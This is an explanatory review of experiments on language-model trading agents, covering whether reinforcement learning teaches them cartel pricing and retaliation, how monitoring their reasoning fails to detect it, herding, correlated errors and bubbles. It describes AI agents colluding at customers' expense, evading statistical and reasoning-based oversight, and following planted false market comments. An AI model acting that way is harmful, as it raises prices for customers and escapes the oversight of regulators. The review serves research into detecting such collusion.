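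Lee and Park reasonably conclude that monitoring written reasoning is not enough on its own. They go further in their subtitle, claiming that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", but a reader looking for cooperative intentions would have found them in Sonnet's reasoning.

Sonnet may also have scored low because its prices were so stable. In the example run that Lee and Park show for three sellers, its prices reached nearly the cartel level within 20 rounds and stayed there. When prices barely move, a statistical test can't detect how one seller responds to another, even if each would retaliate against a price cut. GPT-5's prices collapsed and recovered in the middle of its example run, so the test had much more variation to analyze. An exchange that looked for collusion in trading data alone would face the same problem, because a stable arrangement leaves few deviations to study.

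## What does reinforcement learning teach a language-model agent about collusion?

In the experiments so far, small language models trained with profit as the reward learned whatever behavior was profitable against their training partners, as long as they already tried it occasionally. Tran and Yu trained models to set prices against several partners. Some of the agents charged cartel-like prices that a rival could have undercut at a profit. Others charged the same prices but responded to price cuts, sometimes strongly enough to make the cuts unprofitable. Ordinary prices and profits looked the same for both kinds of agent, so the researchers had to force price cuts to tell them apart.

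Researchers now fine-tune language models directly on trading rewards, as *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) points out, and usually take the market around the model as given. Tran and Yu varied the model's rival in the market.

### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Most of the experiments use the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, in which the product costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is 1.47 and the cartel price is 1.92. The test works like this:

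1. Two agents play for a while. The researchers save the state of the market, including each agent's history and notes.
2. They copy everything. In the copy, they replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single period. The lower price is either 10% below the agent's own or whatever would earn the most in that period.
3. Both versions continue for several periods with the same random draws, including those a language model uses to choose its words.
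4. The researchers compare the rival's prices in the two versions, and the profits of the agent that made the cut.

Suppose both agents charge 2.00 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.80. If the rival charges 1.80 in the next period of the copy but 2.00 in the original, it has matched the full cut, and its response is 1. If it charges 2.00 in both, its response is 0.

The method depends on the two versions being identical apart from the cut. When Tran and Yu ran it without a cut, a model on their own computers gave the same answer in both versions 94–98% of the time. A model they reached through OpenAI's interface did so only 23–45% of the time. This inconsistency adds noise to the GPT results but doesn't bias them.

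Even a seller that cares only about today's profit will lower its price when its rival does, typically by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. A price response therefore shows enforcement only if it is larger than that and the original cut loses money for the seller that made it.

Tran and Yu also tested placebos, agents that can't collude because they trade alone or care only about the current period. If a placebo produces the same high prices, fear of retaliation can't be the reason. They also changed the scale, for example by multiplying all prices and costs by ten. Any equilibrium, collusive or not, keeps the same collusion index after such a change, so a different index suggests that the agents learned a rule tied to particular numbers.

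The final tests used agents told to punish deviations. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was told to hold the cartel price and answer any cut with one period at the competitive price. Its response was 1.72 and the cut lost money, so the test can detect punishment. In a Kyle market, traders with similar instructions responded clearly to deviations when they could see each other's orders. When they could see only the total order flow, they kept reacting to random orders and showed no significant response to real deviations.

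### What each partner taught

The main model trained was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it charged a median price of 8.60, earned 13% of the competitive profit and did not respond to its rival.

Training against copies of itself brought the agent's price down to 1.50 within 50 rounds. In testing, it set all but 2 of 8,000 prices at its cost plus 0.50, and it did not respond to a forced price cut. When the researchers multiplied prices and costs by ten, it still added only 0.50 to its cost and charged 10.50. The competitive price was now 14.73, so it earned about a ninth of the competitive profit. Its copies never undercut it systematically during training, so it had no reason to connect its own price with a rival's.

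In the Kyle market, self-play taught the agent only to order the number in its prompt. If the asset was worth 1.46 more than average, it bought 1.46 units. The results looked much more like a cartel's. When the standard deviation of random orders was twice that of the asset's value, two copies reached a collusion index of 1.18 and earned 15% more than competing traders would. But the agent followed the same rule when it traded alone, and a version trained only on current profit learned it too.

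In that market, a competing trader would order 1.41 units per unit of value and a cartel member 1.06, so an agent that orders exactly 1 seems to be holding back. With half as much random trading, the competitive order is 0.71. An agent that had also learned to order 1 in that setting scored −1.62, meaning it traded far more aggressively than a competing trader would.

A scripted **tit-for-tat partner** starts at the cartel price and then copies the agent's last price. If the agent cuts its price, it wins customers for one period before the partner matches the cut. Agents trained on both current and future profit learned to stay at the cartel price, while one trained only on current profit undercut until prices were competitive.

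When Tran and Yu paired the far-sighted agent with a copy of itself, both charged 2.00, twice their cost. Neither responded to a 10% price cut by the other, so the cut was profitable. All three training runs ended this way. The agent had learned not to provoke a punisher, but it had never seen a partner cut its price first, so it had no practice responding. A similar experiment in the Kyle market, with a scripted rival that punished large orders, also produced agents that limited the size of their orders but did not retaliate against each other.

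**The third partner cheats.** It charges the cartel price, but from the third period on it cuts that price by 10–25% in about half the periods. Only a costly price war stops it. If the agent responds to a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the partner's reduced price, the partner stops cutting its price for ten periods.

The agent learned to play tit-for-tat itself, copying its partner's last price, but never learned to fight this price war. Copying is immediately profitable if the partner has already returned to the cartel price.

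### Two pairs with the same prices

This is how a pair trained against tit-for-tat compares with a pair trained against the cheater, using the first training run of each:

| | Tit-for-tat partner | Cheating partner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit, as a multiple of the competitive profit | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Rival's response to a 10% cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the cut over nine periods | +0.39 | −0.18 |

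The gains are in units of one period's competitive profit, which is 0.223 per potential customer. Under the demand formula, each seller earns 0.333 when both charge 2.00. A seller that cuts its price to 1.80 earns 0.421 in that period, a gain of 0.39 units. If the rival doesn't respond, the seller keeps the whole gain.

If the rival copies the price cut, it charges 1.80 in the next period, while the seller that made the cut has copied the rival's old price and is back at 2.00. That seller earns 0.237, a loss of 0.43 units. If both then stay at 1.80, each loses a further 0.03 units per period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first seller's total over nine periods is a loss of about 0.18 units, in line with the measured result.

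This is weak enforcement. The two copies may instead take turns charging the lower price, so that the seller alternately gains 0.39 and loses 0.43. Tran and Yu calculate that the price cut then loses money only if the discount factor is above 0.91. At 0.95, the seller would lose 0.18 in total if the two alternated forever, but it would gain 0.20 over the first nine periods because it has the lower price again in the ninth. Whether a borderline pair counts as enforcing therefore depends partly on how many periods the researchers count.

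Small price cuts were profitable even when the rival matched them, because the price of 2.00 is slightly above the cartel price. If both sellers move to 1.90, both earn a little more. Cuts of 20% clearly lost money.

The result also varied between training runs that differed only in their random numbers. In seven of nine runs, the copies held a price of about 2.00. In four of those seven, cutting the price by 10% lost money, though only narrowly in two of them. In the other two runs, prices collapsed to cost or below. One pair kept answering low prices with lower ones. In the other pair, a copy would occasionally charge its cost for no reason, and both could then get stuck at that price. All nine agents had behaved much alike in training, so a developer could not have predicted from the training results alone which pairs would enforce a high price and which would let prices collapse.

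Tran and Yu also put one agent of each type in the same market, and both again charged 2.00. When the rival cut its price, the cheater-trained agent followed and made the cut unprofitable, but it could profitably undercut the rival. A statistical analysis of their normal prices would have found nothing, because those prices hardly moved.

### Why no language model found the price war

Answering cheats with a war would have been more profitable than matching them. A war costs 27% of one period's competitive profit, but an agent that answered every cheat with one would still earn 5% more over a session. Early in a session, a single war would have earned about one period's competitive profit more than matching, so delayed rewards don't explain the failure to learn this either.

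The nine cheater-trained agents rarely tried a war. Each fought between 5 and 23 in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. Training compared each response with the average profit of its group, so when all eight sessions in a group matched the cheat and earned the same, the model learned nothing from them. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a learned forecast of profit instead of the group's average, also matched cheats and rarely tried a war.

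Agents can find matching by chance more easily than a price war, because the prompt includes the rival's last price but not the war price. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34", which is low enough to count as a war, most of the trained agents opened at 1.34. No rival had cheated, so the agents were copying the price rather than responding to cheating.

Larger models may not do better. Four untrained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters fought only 2 price wars in 31,543 answers. Q-learners did discover price wars, because they try every price at random. After three million periods, 49 out of 50 used them in at least a tenth of their answers. When Q-learners trained for closer to the language models' 100,000 periods, only one in 50 used them at all.

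### What happened when the researchers forced it

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's answers to a cheat with a war, and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. Little changed for the first 70 to 90 rounds of training, but then the agent began to choose war on its own. By the end, war made up 30–58% of the answers it chose itself across the four runs. In the first run, the partner cheated 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8, and the agent's profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the competitive level.

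The agent learned from the forced price wars only when the training update included them. When the researchers instead forced the low price in periods without cheating, the agent mostly learned to charge that price at random.

Learning to fight price wars did not reliably make the agents punish price cuts by their own copies. In three of the four runs, the copies settled at 2.00 and responded to a 10% cut by matching it once, so the cut was profitable. Two of these agents fought wars mainly after a cut from the cartel price, where the cheater had always started in training. The third fought them only early in a session. Its prompt showed the period number, and its training sessions had lasted 16 periods.

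The copies from the remaining run answered every price cut with a bigger one, and every cut tested lost money. Retaliating this readily can also wipe out both copies' profits. In one of that pair's 40 sessions, the copies started at different prices, and the resulting price war ended with both charging their cost. In another experiment with fewer forced wars, one agent's copies fell into a price war at or below cost in all 40 sessions.

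The table counts the outcomes across the main experiments. "High prices" means two copies kept a price at least halfway from the competitive level to the cartel level.

| Trainee and partner | Runs | Learned the war | High prices | Enforced against a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, tit-for-tat | 3 | not applicable | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, cheater | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| The same, trained with PPO | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
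| Three other small models, cheater | 9 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, cheater, one war in ten forced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Q-learner, cheater | 50 | 49 | 14 | 10 |

### Q-learners under the same test

Tran and Yu trained Q-learners against each other, as Calvano and colleagues had. When they forced one agent to cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much, and the forced cut lost money. The rival also lowered its price by about the same amount after a forced price *rise*, which confirms Epivent and Lambin's odd finding. The cheater-trained language models instead respond to a rise by raising their own prices, as one would expect from an agent that copies its rival.

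In the Kyle market, Q-learners again limited their trading without any enforcement. Their collusion index was 0.86, but when one learner deviated and earned an extra 23% of a period's competitive profit, its rival did not respond. Learners that cared only about current profit traded even less, and the effect disappeared when learners also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. A lone Q-learner with no concern for the future also traded too little, by about a third. Because a trader with no rival cannot collude, this is good evidence for the learning bias that Dou and colleagues described.

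The evidence for retaliation in a nearly noiseless market is less clear. The rival's response was positive in all five sets of runs but statistically significant in only three. It was also too weak to deter the deviation, which still gained about 1% of a period's competitive profit. By contrast, Dou and colleagues had found that their traders' restraint was at least approximately enforced.

### Prompted models

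None of the traders that only followed a prompt showed convincing signs of retaliation in the Kyle market. Across these traders and the self-play agents, 2 of 140 tests found a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. Many of these traders still had cartel-like scores. Without reasoning, models barely adjusted their orders to the depth of the market, so a pair of Qwen3-8B traders scored −5.10 in a thin market and 1.37 in a deep one. With reasoning, GPT-5.4-nano ordered about half as much with one rival as with none, which is close to the cartel order for two traders. But it ordered the same amount with two rivals as with one.

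GPT-5.5 came closest to the competitive outcome. In the deeper market, it ordered 2.00 units per unit of value when alone, 1.41 with one rival and 1.14 with two. The theoretical values are 2.00, 1.41 and 1.15.

GPT-5.2 was the only prompted model to punish price cuts in the pricing game without being told to. It used the prompt and memory files of Fish and colleagues, and it matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a short-sighted seller would have matched about 37% of the cut. Its written plans included the rule "match exactly; do not undercut". But only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

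Tran and Yu restarted one of those two sessions with the same history and plans, but told the model that only current profit counted. Its response fell to 0.40, about what a short-sighted seller would do. The written rule evidently affected its response only when future profit counted. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for language-model agents that check each other's work and jointly waive a rule. Their collusion continued after the incentive that produced it was gone, and it persisted through the agents' memory. The tasks are very different, and the GPT-5.2 result comes from four forced cuts in one session, so neither finding settles what would happen among traders.

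These tests also weaken one piece of the evidence about GPT-4. Fish and colleagues had found that a seller's price tended to be about 1 cent lower after its rival priced 10 cents below its usual level. When Tran and Yu told an open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b, to care only about current profit, the same analysis found a drop of about 2 cents, even though fear of future retaliation could not have mattered to the model. Written warnings were no better as evidence, since some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

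### How far the results reach

The trained models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people usually deploy as trading agents. Each faced one rival, and most experiments had only a few training runs. With four enforcing pairs out of nine, the true share of such pairs could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. The Kyle market has no order book or inventory. The test forces a deviation for only one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only longer deviations. Tran and Yu say their findings don't rule out collusion by language-model agents.

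The most worrying result is that an agent can learn to enforce collusion as a by-product of learning to exploit a cheater. This result also depends on the agent meeting a copy of itself or a similar agent, which could happen if competing firms used the same trained model.

More varied training might produce less brittle behaviour. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, trained a language-model seller to bargain with many buyers at once. Its learned behaviour carried over to price ranges and market structures it had not seen in training, unlike the fixed markup of Qwen3-0.6B. However, it was the only seller, so it had nobody to collude with. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), training against a diverse mix of partners taught agents to work out a good response to each partner during play, and led to cooperation.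 An agent trained that way might learn a more general response to price cuts than one trained against a single scripted cheater.

Training can also push prices in a chosen direction. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated five language-model firms whose customers each compared three prices and bought from the cheapest. The firms tended to compete too hard, and on average 87% of those run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, though none run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to keep the market stable, running it against fixed copies of its original version, and it outscored all the other models they tested. Their score rewards survival, steady prices and profit but does not penalise prices for being too high, so a stable cartel could score well.

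*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training enforcement directly, using the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. When each model trained on its own reward in the ordinary way, the models became greedy and stopped cooperating, much as self-play led Tran and Yu's sellers to near-competitive prices.

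A method called Advantage Alignment changed this. It adds a term to each action's score that multiplies the action's benefit to the opponent by how well the agent has been doing. The agent therefore gets extra credit for helping the opponent after a good run and for hurting the opponent after a bad one. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. This behaviour benefits everyone involved in a prisoner's dilemma, but between competing sellers it would enforce a cartel at the customers' expense.

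The method needs the opponent's rewards during training, which independent firms would not normally share. A single developer could still use it on copies of its own model, and the trained agent no longer needs those rewards when it plays.

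## What happens when language models trade with one another in an experimental event market?

Language models can combine simple pieces of private information by trading, but their prices become unreliable when each trader has to infer a lot from the others' trades. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more copies barely improves the price. The experiments measured price accuracy or how traders used information. None tested whether a trader would retaliate against another, so they are not evidence of collusion.

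### Three traders who each know part of the answer

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three language-model traders private clues and let them trade a Yes-or-No contract on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three statements about the company's sales in countries A, B and C, each equally likely to be true or false. The traders' combined clues were always enough to determine the answer.

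An LMSR formula set the prices, with depth b = 100. The traders took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, and each started with £1,000. Their prompts listed past trades and showed how far various purchases would move the price, so poor arithmetic shouldn't have mattered much.

There were four levels of difficulty. The last column shows the prices that would result if each of the three traders moved the price to its own best estimate and knew the others did the same.

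| Level | Each trader knows | Yes wins if | The facts | Ideal prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All true | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | A and B true, C false | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All true | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Hardest | Two facts, a different pair for each trader | Exactly two are true | All true | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

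At the easy level, the first trader knows that A is true. The chance that B or C is also true is 75%, so the trader moves the price to 0.75. The second trader knows that B is true and can tell from the price that A is true, because otherwise the price would be 0.25. It therefore buys until the price is close to 1.

At the hardest level, the first trader knows B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B. They could work out the answer like this:

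1. The first trader sees that B and C are true. Yes wins only if A is false, so it sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been false, it would have set the price at zero.
2. The second trader sees that A and C are true and leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been false, the first trader's price would have told it that B was true. It would then have known the answer and moved the price to 1 or zero.
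3. The third trader sees that A and B are true. Because the second trader left the price alone, C must be true too. All three facts are true, so the answer is No and the price should fall to zero.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle. The models could describe the puzzle when asked about it separately, but Galanis found no sign in their notes that any of them recognised it in the market.

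The first wave of 1,772 markets ran in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Eight of the twelve teams were three copies of one model, and the other four were mixed. The median final price of the correct outcome was 0.91. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In the table, a final price is "close" if it was within 0.1 of the truth and "badly wrong" if it was more than 0.9 away.

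| Level | Median price of correct outcome, January | Close, January | Close, April | Badly wrong, January | Badly wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Hardest | 0.5 | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The perfect score at the medium level doesn't require the traders to learn from one another. The third trader always trades last, and it knows that C is false, which is enough to settle the question.

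At the hardest level, two-thirds of the April markets ended within 0.1 of 0.5, compared with 38% in January. Each of the three traders would estimate 0.5 from its own two facts alone, so the stronger models seem to have read their own clues correctly but failed to work out what the others' trades revealed. Galanis concludes that more capable models replaced confident errors with indecision. That describes the hardest level well, but at the hard level the April teams were badly wrong slightly more often than the four most capable January teams (18.8% against 16.0%).

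Each level always used the same facts, so a team that leaned towards Yes could do well at one level and badly at another because of that lean alone. The weakest teams' prices drifted to about 0.75 at both the hard and the hardest levels, although the answer was Yes at one and No at the other.

### What the traders told each other, and when

In half of the markets, traders could post a public comment with each trade. They also wrote notes that only they could read on later turns. These notes averaged 84 words, and the comments averaged 40. Because a comment's length doesn't show how much it reveals, Galanis also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's clue, withheld it or lied about it. Traders were most guarded in the first round.

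A trader with more trades to come has a reason to hide what it knows, because others would use the information before it could. On its last turn, it loses nothing by being honest. A trader that planned ahead would therefore hide its clue at first and reveal it on its last turn. In a nine-round market, the three traders' last turns are rounds 7, 8 and 9.

The traders instead became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9. The third trader always moves in these rounds, so the pattern may have more to do with its position than with the round numbers. Round 6 of a nine-round market is nobody's last turn, since the third trader moves again in round 9, and the first two traders were hardly more open on their last turns than in the first round. So no trader seems to have taken account of how many turns it had left.

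Galanis also told some traders to maximise profit over all their rounds and others to consider only the current one. This changed neither how accurate prices were nor how open the comments were. The price result is weak evidence about planning, because in theory both kinds of trader should reach the right price. The comments are better evidence that the instruction to think ahead had no effect.

Tacit collusion and spoofing both take several steps. A market maker that keeps its spread wide gives up profit now to avoid competition later, and a spoofer pays to place bids that help it only when it sells later. A bot that ignores its remaining turns is unlikely to devise either strategy from a prompt. Training can still produce these strategies, as it did for the Q-learners, and a developer can also write the steps into the prompt.

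Galanis analysed only the January models' comments, so this test did not cover the stronger models in the April markets. Tran and Yu's experiments also provide some evidence of forward-looking behaviour in another model, GPT-5.2, which responded more strongly to price cuts when future profit counted.

### How many forecasters are ten copies worth?

A market price can be more accurate than any single trader because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If one trader overestimates the chance of rain and another underestimates it, their trades push the price in opposite directions. But copies of the same model may all overestimate it, so their mistakes may not cancel out.

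Begin and colleagues measured this with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The copies answered two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a quiz built around common misconceptions, and bet on their answers in an LMSR market. The researchers calculated how strongly each pair of copies' errors correlated across the questions, and the correlation averaged 0.70.

Suppose each copy gets 30% of the questions wrong. If their errors were independent, whenever one copy was wrong, another would be wrong 30% of the time. With a correlation of 0.70, that rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%.

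The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as reliable as the group's. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of N independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/N. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is larger:

σ² · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

Dividing σ² by this gives the effective number, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For ten copies with ρ = 0.70, it is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3, or about 1.4. However many copies join, the number can never exceed 1/ρ:

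| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.40 | ρ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The markets behaved much as the formula predicts. Markets with 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies picked the right answer between 66% and 70% of the time, and a single copy with no market was right 70% of the time. These differences are within the margin of error.

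Much of the correlation seems to come from preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. In another pair of models it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the version without this training did little better than guessing, and random guesses have less correlated errors.

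A higher correlation does not necessarily make a market worse. Preference training also raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, and one good forecaster can be more useful than two poor ones. Making Llama's answers more random lowered the correlation to 0.21, but it also lowered accuracy to 62%.

Mixing models helped more. Across four small models from different developers, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten different models with a correlation of 0.40 would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Ten bots split evenly between two models would be equivalent to about 1.8, because 20 of the 45 pairs would be copies of the same model, raising the average correlation to about 0.52.

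These figures may not apply to event markets. The quiz targets mistakes that models pick up from common training text, while a bot trading on tomorrow's weather can look up a forecast. The models were small and usually 90–100% confident, and they bet by a fixed rule. People also tend to get the same hard questions wrong, but Begin and colleagues did not measure how correlated a human group's errors would be.

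### Correlated errors and collusion

Suppose the true chance of rain is 50%, but every copy of a model estimates 30%. Each copy trades on its honest estimate, and the price settles at 30 cents. The copies gain nothing from agreeing, and they lose money to any trader with a more accurate estimate.

Colluding traders can leave the price wrong even when their estimates are right. Suppose most of the market thinks the chance of rain is 40%, and two bots know it is 70%. In Dou and colleagues' market, the bots would move the price about two-thirds of the way to the truth, to 60 cents, if they competed. If they colluded, they would move it only halfway, to 55 cents, and earn more.

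You can't tell from a wrong price alone whether the bots share an error or are colluding. The best way to find out is to make one bot trade against the others. The trade makes money on average if the bots share an error, but if they are enforcing collusion, their response makes it lose money.

The test has to follow the trade until the event is decided. In the first example, suppose researchers force one copy to buy Yes shares until the price reaches 40 cents. In an LMSR market with b = 100, the copy pays $15.42 for 44 shares. The other copies still believe that 30 cents is the right price, so they sell until the price returns to that level. The chance of rain is 50%, so the 44 shares will pay $22 on average, and the trade is still profitable on average despite the selling. If the test ended when the price returned to 30 cents, the shares would seem to be worth about $13, and the selling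 would look like retaliation.

It also helps to ask a single bot for its estimate without showing it any trades. If it still estimates 30%, the other bots did not cause the error. Tran and Yu ran a similar check for collusion by training a bot without rivals.

Copies of one model can share a forecasting error and at the same time keep prices high in the pricing game, sometimes enforcing those prices after training. The correlation between bots' forecasts therefore neither proves nor rules out collusion.

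### When similar traders help

Agreement among traders can make prices more accurate if their shared belief is close to the truth. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for one asset whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and then fell to 90. Language-model traders saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value, while other traders bought and sold at random. Separate markets used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and in each one the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders.

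The researchers then added eight comments to every trader's prompt in each round. When the comments were ordinary, mixed market news, the models still made the price more accurate. When all eight claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high, the models made it less accurate. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in one of only random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% under ordinary news.

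The false comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tests whether models follow planted instructions. It is still relevant to event markets, where many bots may read the same news story or social media post just before they trade. A false report could mislead them all at once, and in a thin market there might be few other traders to correct the price.

Ross and colleagues also compared how seven models traded in 64 invented situations. After removing each model's response to the gap between price and value, they found that the remaining behaviour was more similar among more capable models. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

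They calculate that averaging over any number of such models could reduce the variance of this remaining behaviour only from 0.021 to 0.010. Averaging about two independent traders would give the same reduction, which is close to the limit of 2.5 implied by Begin and colleagues' correlation of 0.40. Using different models reduces shared errors, but buying them from different companies may add little.

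### Do language models follow the crowd?

Traders can also make the same mistake by copying each other. Economists say a trader is herding when it sets aside its own information and follows earlier trades.

Herding is sometimes sensible. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and each trader receives a hint that is right 70% of the time. Two traders get favourable hints and buy. A third gets an unfavourable hint, which cancels out one of the others, so it should put the chance at 70%. If the price has already risen to 84 cents, the value implied by two favourable hints, the third trader should sell. If the price has reached only 60 cents, it should buy despite its hint.

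In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier market experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Depending on the version of the experiment, the models based 61–97% of their decisions on their private information, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models disregarded that information and relied on the trading history in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the trend.

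Traders who ignore each other can't start a herd, but they also can't combine what they know. Hansen and Lee found that the models relied too heavily on their own information and sometimes missed a profit by ignoring what earlier trades revealed. The same habit would explain why so many of Galanis's hardest markets ended near 0.5.

The models' behaviour was also easy to change. With extra guidance on maximising profit, they followed earlier trades more often when doing so was profitable, though they still tended not to herd. When a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, they made very few rational decisions.

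The four models are now old, and the experiment did not test them under market stress. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether artificial traders herd more when a market is in distress.

### Bubbles

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much less stable behaviour in a different kind of market. Six traders forecast an asset's price for 50 periods and earned more the closer they came. Their forecasts also set the price:

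price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 comes from an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the value of the dividends. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an inflated forecast nearly comes true.

The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment produced one. Of the 15 language models, o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think produced bubbles in every run, Qwen3-32B did in 40% of runs, and the other ten never did. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout, and GPT-5 Mini stayed very close to 60.

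Mixing the models did not make the market reliably stable. Saxena and colleagues put six different models together. Only two of them had formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 mixed runs. Some of these bubbles began after a long calm period.

The models that had forecast 60 among their own copies changed their approach when they traded with a different model. When Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it started at 60, then switched to following the trend when its forecasts proved wrong. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts and earned more than they did. It also made price swings sharper, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them. A model's behaviour among its own copies is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in a mixed market.

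Event contracts leave less room for bubbles because their price can't rise above a dollar and they eventually pay according to what happened. A bot that holds its shares until the payout gains nothing by matching other traders' mistakes. A bot that plans to sell earlier could still profit from following a trend, and in a thin market its own purchases could help create that trend.

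## Could many bots keep spreads wide on a thin event contract without agreeing to?

In theory, bots could keep spreads wide without agreeing to, most easily if the same few keep meeting on one short-lived contract after another. Newcomers and the rewards that exchanges pay for narrow quotes would make this harder. Nobody seems to have tested whether it happens with real money, but there is now good data on who quotes prices in event markets and how wide the spreads are.

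### Spreads and depth on Polymarket

In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) used archived public order-book data from February to April 2026 to study 600 Polymarket markets, made up of the 100 with the most trading and 500 picked at random from those with at least 100 trades in four weeks. Dubach gives each spread as a share of the midpoint, the price halfway between the best bid and the best offer. The last column below converts some of the median spreads to cents, using the middle of each price range.

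| Price of a Yes share | Markets | Median spread, as a share of the midpoint | Roughly, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 cents | 33 | 18.2% | 0.9 |
| 10–20 cents | 18 | 13.4% | 2.0 |
| 30–40 cents | 21 | 25.8% | 9.0 |
| 40–50 cents | 184 | 4.0% | 1.8 |
| 50–60 cents | 214 | 4.0% | 2.2 |
| 80–90 cents | 15 | 2.2% | 1.9 |

Spreads are typically about 2 cents over much of the range. The cheapest contracts have the narrowest spreads in this table in cents, but those spreads are large relative to the contracts' prices. The 9-cent figure comes from only 21 markets, so it may be unreliable.

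The best bid and best offer hold only about 14% of the shares resting at the ten best prices on each side, so a large order has to fill at several prices. Other things being equal, a contract that had been open twice as long had about 17% more depth, and one with twice the trading volume had about 33% more. The time left until the contract resolved made no clear difference to depth.

Dubach's sample leaves out the least active contracts. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a better idea of thin ones. It covers 673 Polymarket contracts that had an outcome priced between 0.5 and 5 cents on September 24, 2026, and at least two weeks left to run. In 514 of them, the orders resting on the book were worth less than $100,000 in total. The median cost of buying 10,000 shares in these thin markets was 6.6 times the midpoint. With a midpoint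 of 2 cents, that would be $1,320 instead of $200. In the 159 deeper markets, the same purchase typically cost 12% more than the midpoint.

None of this is evidence of collusion. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the spread as compensation for the risk that market makers take. Capital is another cost, because Polymarket sellers must cover the full payout in advance. Someone who sells 10,000 Yes shares at 3 cents ties up $9,700 of their own money, perhaps for weeks, to earn at most $300.

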